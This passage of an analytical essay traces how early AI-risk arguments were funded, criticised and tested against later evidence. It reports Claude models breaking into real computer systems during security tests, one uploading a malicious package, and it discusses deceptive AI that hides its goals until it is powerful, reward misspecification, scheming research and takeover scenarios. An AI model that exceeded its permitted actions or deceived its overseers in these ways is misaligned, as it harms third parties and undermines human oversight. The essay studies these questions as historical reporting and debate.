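A year later, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous rate. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) attributes the grant mainly to a very positive review of "logical induction", the result that had been confidential in 2016. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements in a way that respects both the logical links between them and the patterns among those already settled. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. The foundation had also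 made more grants for AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

One enthusiastic review is weak evidence if the funder has been looking for one. If one expert in ten would love a mediocre result, a foundation that consults ten experts has a 65% chance of finding at least one admirer. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had not previously found anyone of this standing who was as excited about MIRI's work. In the foundation's favour, the review concerned a result that no outside expert had assessed in 2016, and the foundation said that it would not normally make such a grant based on one review. It was still sceptical of most of its advisers' arguments, but it now thought there was a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, the kind of claim that Thorstad later criticised.

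### How Karnofsky changed his mind

MIRI announced the first grant on 6 September 2016. The same day, Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, explained why he now took the risk from AI much more seriously. He had at first guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying and weren't bothering to explain them to people who were worried. The difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of those reasons. He changed his view after getting to know AI researchers better, watching how they received *Superintelligence* and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

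This is a good answer to the question of what experts' silence meant in 2012. Karnofsky had assumed there was an unpublished rebuttal, and he went to find out. His change of mind is better evidence than most, because he had publicly taken the opposite view and said what might persuade him. But he had spent those years working with people who were worried about AI. Beckstead and Amodei both commented on the draft of his 2012 critique and took part in the 2016 review, so the two assessments were not independent.

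He had also revised his opinion of the people who gave the warning. Two of the three topics in his longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, were the potential of the people and ideas in effective altruism and the importance of metrics and "feedback loops". In 2012, the lack of feedback loops had been one of his main complaints about the Singularity Institute. He still did not support MIRI's mathematics, as the grant decision shows. The reviewers had assessed a handful of papers, and someone could agree with all their criticisms and still think that AI was dangerous.

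### Reasoning transparency

Muehlhauser had by then left MIRI and joined Open Philanthropy. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), he explained how the foundation wanted people to write, so that a reader could see what a conclusion was based on and how much to trust it. He recommended opening with a summary that links to the detailed argument for each main point.

The guide borrows much from academic writing. Open Philanthropy approved of methods sections, open data, conflict-of-interest statements and pre-registration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. But it complained that scientists often say little in their papers about how confident they are in each claim, and sometimes cite a whole book without a page number. Stating one's confidence was a habit on LessWrong, where Muehlhauser had been asking for proper citations since 2011.

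Suppose a report includes the claim that AI will probably match human researchers by 2060, and cites a book in a footnote. A writer who followed the guide might give the claim a 60% probability, cite the page with the survey it came from, and mention that they had read the survey's summary but not checked its data, so that a critic would know where to start.

This makes checking easier, but somebody still has to do it. Readers may also trust a writer more because of the candour, even though a person can report their confidence honestly and still be badly overconfident.

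The foundation also limited its own openness. In September 2016, ten days after it published the MIRI decision, Open Philanthropy said it would stop trying to explain its thinking fully enough for outsiders to understand and criticise every decision. Its page on the MIRI grant gave conclusions about the research programme and left the detailed reasons for later. The following year, Dewey published his own assessment of part of the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum and invited comments. In February 2017, Karnofsky acknowledged in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that some effective altruists were frustrated with how the foundation handled public discussion.

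### Studies of the merged community

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treated the AI safety community as an epistemic culture and analysed four sites where it forms and spreads its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They give the example of a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and keeps up with safety research through the community's forums. In this example, the people who recruited the student also supply much of what the student reads.

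That fits the problem of counting one opinion many times. But it describes how beliefs spread, and true beliefs can spread that way too, as when medical students learn from the people who train them. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show whether this one is more closed than most. When somebody posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post got three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow, the poster explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

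Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at a 2026 conference, counted who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or on AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased software. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

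If safety researchers seldom work with people who start from different assumptions, some mistakes will probably take longer to find. However, by the same keywords, 51% of those authors had a record that mixed the two subjects, so the separation is less complete than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics, not rationalists with Oxford philosophers, and their data included neither preprints nor blog posts. Their count does show that thousands of safety papers now go through peer review at conferences, though many of the authors may have no connection with the merged community.

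Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asked more directly whether anybody checks the results. His pilot, published in July, covered ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central result.

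Ten papers are very few. For a count of zero out of *n*, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie used is:

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²)

With *n* = 10, that is 27.8%, so the pilot is compatible with more than a quarter of such papers citing outside checks. Navaie coded all ten alone, and plans a sample of at least 30 with a second coder. He chose papers by research area, not by community, so they may be weak evidence about people who came from LessWrong or Oxford. The test is rather harsh, because other teams usually try to replicate a result after it has appeared, when the original paper can no longer cite them. Papers in most other fields might do just as badly, but the pilot did not include any for comparison.

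### Pressure on critics

Checking also depends on whether people feel free to publish what they find. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers in the community, published a critique of the study of existential risk. They thought the field lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on one outlook, based on transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority).

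Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that "Democratising Risk" was the most emotionally draining paper she or Kemp had ever written. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and the pair chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers were helpful and argued on the merits. But some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending the people who funded the field. Cremer and Kemp said that they lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and they thought that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism reacted worse to it.

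This is one side's account of private conversations, and Cremer named nobody, so outsiders can't check it. She and Kemp did not know whether funders would have punished anyone. The fear could do harm even if it was mistaken, because researchers who expect to lose their funding may keep quiet without being threatened. Other members of the community thanked the pair privately and said they would not have dared to write the paper. Academic authors also worry about offending senior colleagues, but they can usually apply to several funders, and an anonymous referee risks much less by being blunt.

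MacAskill replied under the post that he was sorry about what had happened, and offered to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another reader called this a "beautifully accepting response". Some reviewers had already told Cremer and Kemp that the community was diverse and welcomed criticism, and one essay defending it is titled "Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics". Some evidence supports that view. When Karnofsky attacked the Singularity Institute on its supporters' own website, many of them praised him. But Karnofsky ran an organisation with its own donors and did not need the institute's money. Cremer and Kemp wanted funders to spread grant decisions more widely so that critics would not depend on the people they criticised, whereas under MacAskill's offer critics would still have had to ask him for money.

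## Comparing the early judgments with later evidence

By the 2020s, people could check many of the early claims. Members of the merged community had reviewed old predictions and arguments, philosophers had examined the main theses in journals, and some AI systems were capable enough to test the warnings on.

### Sixty years of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether anyone's predictions of when AI would match human abilities deserved trust. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Oxford institute and Kaj Sotala at MIRI, so the study came from both groups. Two MIRI researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which included a timeline. Armstrong converted each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the stated year if it was a year with a 50% chance.

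The predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart, so most of the predictions must have been badly wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts expect AI just in time to save their own lives. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the person's likely death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would be a good reason to ignore AI researchers on this question.

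But they had misread their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. One column recorded how each person reached a prediction, and 62 entries in it read "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated these 62 entries as the experts' predictions. Five people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new count, which sorts people by occupation.

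| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they seem to differ. People who worked on human-level AI expected it soonest, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts considers this one of the few plausible biases in such predictions, and thinks the predictions may still be fairly informative.

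The mistake went uncorrected for four years. During that time the journal article *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) again judged experts' timelines to be unreliable. Grace could spot the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, but a referee who read only the text of the 2012 paper could not have.

### Garfinkel's objections

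Before Ben Garfinkel questioned how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, he questioned the arguments themselves. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk to effective altruists in London, he observed that the published case for an AI catastrophe consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. People were changing careers because of these arguments, though hardly any sceptical expert had gone through them and explained point by point what was wrong.

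Garfinkel went into more detail in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In the classic stories, one system usually leaps far ahead of everything else in a short time. Garfinkel thought it more likely that AI would take over tasks gradually. By the time one system could do everything a person can, the world would already be full of other very capable systems, and people would have seen smaller failures and had years to learn from them.

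Another objection was that the stories treat building an intelligent system and giving it a goal as separate jobs, when in machine learning the two usually happen together. Suppose programmers train a cleaning robot in simulation and reward it only for removing dust. It will soon rip open the sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. The programmers will notice this long before the robot is clever enough to threaten anyone, and they won't be able to sell it until they find a better way to convey what people want from a cleaner. Work on giving AI the right goals would then be part of making it useful, and there would be less of a race to finish that work before superintelligence arrived.

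Garfinkel also criticised the inference from instrumental convergence. He argued that predicting a technology requires looking at how people will develop it as well as at the range of possible designs. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers reliably build aeroplanes with the windows shut. Similarly, even if most of the goals an AI could have would lead it to do terrible things, that alone doesn't show that the AIs people build will have such goals.

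He said these doubts cut his estimate of the risk of an existential accident by roughly a factor of ten. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (Garfinkel), an online discussion of the interview, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1%. He still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, because so few people worked on it and every other way of improving the distant future was also uncertain.

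Some readers agreed that the arguments had lacked serious opponents. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* makes "We have no good critics" one of its main points, but it adds that disaster doesn't require a sudden leap, since an AI could improve gradually in a laboratory and already be superintelligent when it got out. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* argues that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's published debate with Hanson. Wei Dai objected that LessWrong users, himself included, had noticed many of the problems years before. Garfinkel agreed that some people had, and named Hanson and Grace.

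A stronger reply was that an AI might be deceptive, appearing to have good goals throughout its training and acting on its real ones only once it was powerful enough to get away with it. Garfinkel answered that less capable systems would try this too, and that some would fail and get caught. This answer is reasonable if progress is gradual and many companies are training many systems, but it is less reassuring if people see the warnings and carry on anyway.

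One commenter thought that the language model GPT-3, released that year, didn't fit Garfinkel's account of how AI acquires goals. Developers first train such a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and only later train it to behave as an assistant. That order is closer to the classic story than the way a cleaning robot is trained. But the old worry about a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally has held up poorly, because these assistants usually understand what a person means by a request.

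Garfinkel and his readers disagreed about what the community used to believe. He remembered a strong feeling, a few years earlier, that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem and that human-level AI would probably come soon and suddenly. Another researcher remembered people at key organisations saying in 2017 that something else had already replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Much of the rethinking had happened in conversations and private documents, which outsiders could not check. Garfinkel found the newer arguments more plausible, but some of them consisted of only a couple of blog posts. He gave the example of an exchange in which Paul Christiano set out a different account of the danger, Hanson criticised it using the economics of hiring agents, and Christiano replied, after which the discussion gradually stopped.

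### What the philosophers found

Academic philosophers examined the arguments at greater length. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but doubted that they would then improve themselves fast enough to soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of new drugs approved in America per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and people into it. A single slow step can also limit progress. If programmers eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time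 but can't reduce the rest, the program becomes only ten times faster.

Thorstad found little in Chalmers or Bostrom to overcome these doubts. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in what someone designs, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person did not. Thorstad replied that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

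He is right that Chalmers needed much more evidence. But an intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas keep getting harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) borrows a ratio from economics that captures this:

r = λ / β

Here λ measures how much faster research goes when there are more researchers, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose that AI programs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that doubling the quality of their software is like doubling their number. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last when β is 0.5, so progress speeds up, and twice as long when β is 2, so progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but whether there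 is an explosion depends on whether r is above 1. Good estimates of r for the most advanced AI are hard to get.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, and a co-author answered the sceptics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They concluded that both the weak and strong forms of the hypothesis still deserve serious attention. They explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that, because they were writing for a journal, they couldn't use arguments that relied on priors they had made up without published evidence. This restriction excludes a lot of guesswork, but also much of what people disagree about, because people have only made-up priors for many parts of the question. A commenter under *Rebooting the Singularity* advised them to recheck some values of r that they had taken from another paper. A referee might easily miss mistakes in such values.

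AI researchers were divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when they were asked how likely it is that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, their median answer was "41-60%", the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but his arguments establish much less than that.

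In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out a gap in Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence: even if resources would help an AI with almost any goal, it doesn't follow that the AI would probably pursue them. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require them to give up too much and would probably fail. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and invent new technology on the way.

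To make the claim precise, Gallow imagined a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would be more likely than chance to make. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its desires as they are, and choices that give it more options later. He found no general tendency to seek resources, better technology or its own survival, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

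Gallow had posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on LessWrong to get comments. One reader thought he had compared the wrong things. Suppose a machine can either reach one outcome directly or improve its technology first and then choose among nine others. If its desires are random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will start by improving its technology. Yet between any two particular plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. The example shows well how a tendency to keep options open can in practice amount to something very like seeking power. Gallow replied to such objections that he had used standard decision theory and the most natural way of choosing desires at random, and he asked critics to propose a better one. He admitted that his three tendencies may conflict in a real decision and that he had no idea which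 would prevail.

Nate Sharadin's later paper, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argued that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither leading account supports his conclusion about danger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argued that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This conflicts with one of the three tendencies Gallow found. *Philosophical Studies* published both Gallow's paper and this one.

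As far as the published versions show, peer review made these arguments more precise but didn't change anyone's mind. In the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the journal version he called them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. A referee also pressed him to discuss the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, which he did in a footnote. He reached the same conclusion in both versions. The philosophers did make a difference by separating claims that readers of *Superintelligence* could easily confuse. Someone who has read Gallow can still believe that AI is dangerous, but needs more than the usefulness of resources to support that belief.

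Much of this criticism came from programmes with ties to the people being criticised. Thorstad wrote his working paper at the Global Priorities Institute, which also supported the work of Southan and colleagues, and Gallow wrote his draft on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety. That counts in the community's favour, though it also means few of these critics were complete outsiders.

### The forecasting tournament

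Philosophers could show that an argument had gaps, but not how likely its conclusion was. In 2022 a team that included the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried another approach, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other dangers. Over about four months, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams and read other teams' reasoning.

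Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap, even with rewards for persuasive reasoning. People who still disagree this much after sharing their evidence probably started with very different priors, in which case Aumann's agreement theorem doesn't apply. The experts were not a random sample of their fields, and many had some connection with effective altruism.

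In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, checked the short-term forecasts and found that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems did it in July 2025.

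All four results depend on how fast AI was improving, so it is safest to treat them as one piece of evidence. The experts gave that evidence about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI should now favor the experts by about 72 to 28. The implications for extinction are much less clear, because someone can be right about how quickly AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill people. Across all the questions that could be settled by then, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people whose short-term forecasts were more accurate did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk.

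### The early claims in December 2026

The claim that AI could improve very quickly looks much more plausible than it did in 2012. That year, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, and guessed from its age that it probably would not be solved soon. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years. Sixteen years later, AI still falls short of people in some kinds of work, but it often finishes programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky expected rapid progress, though his early predictions were too soon by well over a decade.

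There is also good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, since it writes most of the leading laboratories' code. The size of the speedup is less clear. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed figures that OpenAI published for its own models. It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

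This counts against taking Thorstad's argument about falling research productivity to mean that progress would soon slow. But loss is not the same as intelligence, the fast period is less than a year long, and the figures alone can't separate AI's contribution from that of people's better ideas or more computing power. One year can't confirm the strong claim that machines would go on improving themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed humans.

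Real systems have also misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

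The early warning fits these cases only in part. Capable systems did harm while pursuing a task, without malice. But a model that breaks into a computer because it was told to attack a practice target isn't seeking power for itself, and none of the four cases amounted to a plan to escape human control. The four cases are the kind of lesser failure that Garfinkel predicted people would see well before a catastrophic one.

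They do not show how close the greater ones are. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, alignment research deserves little credit for the low risk, which may rise as the models improve.

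The early scenario that has fared worst is that a small team writes a clever program, which then rewrites itself and overtakes the world. The strongest systems of 2026 come from large companies that train neural networks on huge amounts of data in some of the most expensive buildings ever constructed. Several of these companies are within months of each other, whereas Yudkowsky expected in 2008 that a single project would leap far ahead. None of the leading systems is built from the theorem-proving programs that MIRI studied.

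### Being right and reasoning well

It is tempting to settle the old arguments by counting who was right. But someone can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, and a careful person can be wrong because the evidence available at the time was misleading. How confident people were also matters. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where 0 is perfect. Suppose someone is 99% sure of each of five claims and three come true:

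(3 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) / 5 ≈ 0.39

A person who gave each claim 60% would score 0.24, and one who knew nothing and gave each claim 50% would score 0.25. The confident forecaster scored worse than both, despite being right more often than not.

Yudkowsky saw before almost anyone else that machine intelligence might grow quickly and be hard to control, and anybody who ignored him in 2008 missed something important. But he was also sure of several things that turned out to be false. His successes are good evidence that he notices neglected questions, but much weaker evidence that his probabilities are reliable.

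Garfinkel thought in 2020 that the community might have put about the right amount of effort into AI even if its beliefs had been badly miscalibrated. In 2018 he had estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world worked on the technical safety or governance of AI with the very long term in mind. A 1% chance of catastrophe would have justified hiring more, so people who put the chance at 50% and people who put it at 1% should have done much the same thing. They agree on much less in 2026. Some of them want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, and a measure that drastic is much easier to justify at 50% than at 1%.

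The same caution applies to the sceptics. Whether or not a catastrophe ever happens, someone who said in 2012 that nobody had enough evidence to expect one was probably reasoning well, while someone who dismissed the whole subject as science fiction and not worth even a few hours' reading was not.

### Two readings of the same machines

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argued that engineers now grow AI systems more than they design them, and that nobody can inspect a trained network and determine its goals. They no longer imagined programmers writing those goals line by line. They compared training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweetness so detached from that purpose that they make sweeteners with no calories. Training, they argued, would likewise give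 a superintelligence strange desires that nobody chose, and the superintelligence would destroy humanity while satisfying them. They called for an international halt.

Garfinkel warned in 2018 about "justification drift", in which a community's conclusion stays the same while its reasons change. The book is a fair test of that warning. Technology had changed a great deal since 2008, so new reasons were appropriate, and the opacity of neural networks is a real problem that the early essays did not rely on. But readers should be suspicious that the conclusion became more certain along the way, because when an old argument fails, confidence ought to fall at least a little before a new argument raises it again.

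MacAskill reviewed the book the same month and was disappointed. He too thought that an AI takeover was a serious risk, but he had hoped for an argument that addressed recent machine learning and past criticism. He objected that evolution is a poor model for training. Unlike evolution, developers can correct a system in detail as it learns, use tools that partly reveal what is going on inside it, and test it in thousands of situations, including ones designed to tempt it to misbehave. He also thought that the book assumed a sudden jump from harmless AI to unstoppable AI, and that it treated any misalignment as catastrophic. An AI whose goals differ somewhat from ours might still cooperate rather than risk a war it could lose.

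The incidents of 2026 are consistent with both the book and MacAskill's review. One of the most safety-minded companies in the world had unintentionally trained models that attacked real computers, which a reader could cite in support of the book. A reader who agreed with MacAskill could reply that people discovered the attacks, studied them and published the results, as they should in a gradual process of correction. To decide between the two views, we would have to know whether people would also catch such behaviour in the next, more capable models. The disagreement in 2025 was recognisably the same as in 2008. Yudkowsky and Soares followed an argument to a near-certain conclusion, and MacAskill wanted support for each step before he would be that certain.

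Others doubted how much the evidence of misbehaviour showed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Her trainers were excited because she seemed to have invented a name for it, but she may simply have seen some water and then a bird. Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of scheming were repeating the mistakes of the ape research, with too many striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and frequent descriptions of machines in words that fit people.

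The incidents that Anthropic reported are better evidence than most of those anecdotes, because the models attacked real systems without anyone setting up the situation to provoke it. But the comparison still applies to how people explain the incidents. It is a fact that a model uploaded a malicious package, but saying that it "discounted" evidence is an interpretation, and a model that had merely learned that security exercises are nearly always simulated might have done the same. Controlled tests could help to separate these explanations, for example by giving the same model many versions of the task that vary how obvious it is that the target is real. If the model attacked less often as the signs got clearer, poor judgment would be the likelier explanation. If it recognised a real target and attacked anyway, the people who had worried since 2008 would have a much stronger case.
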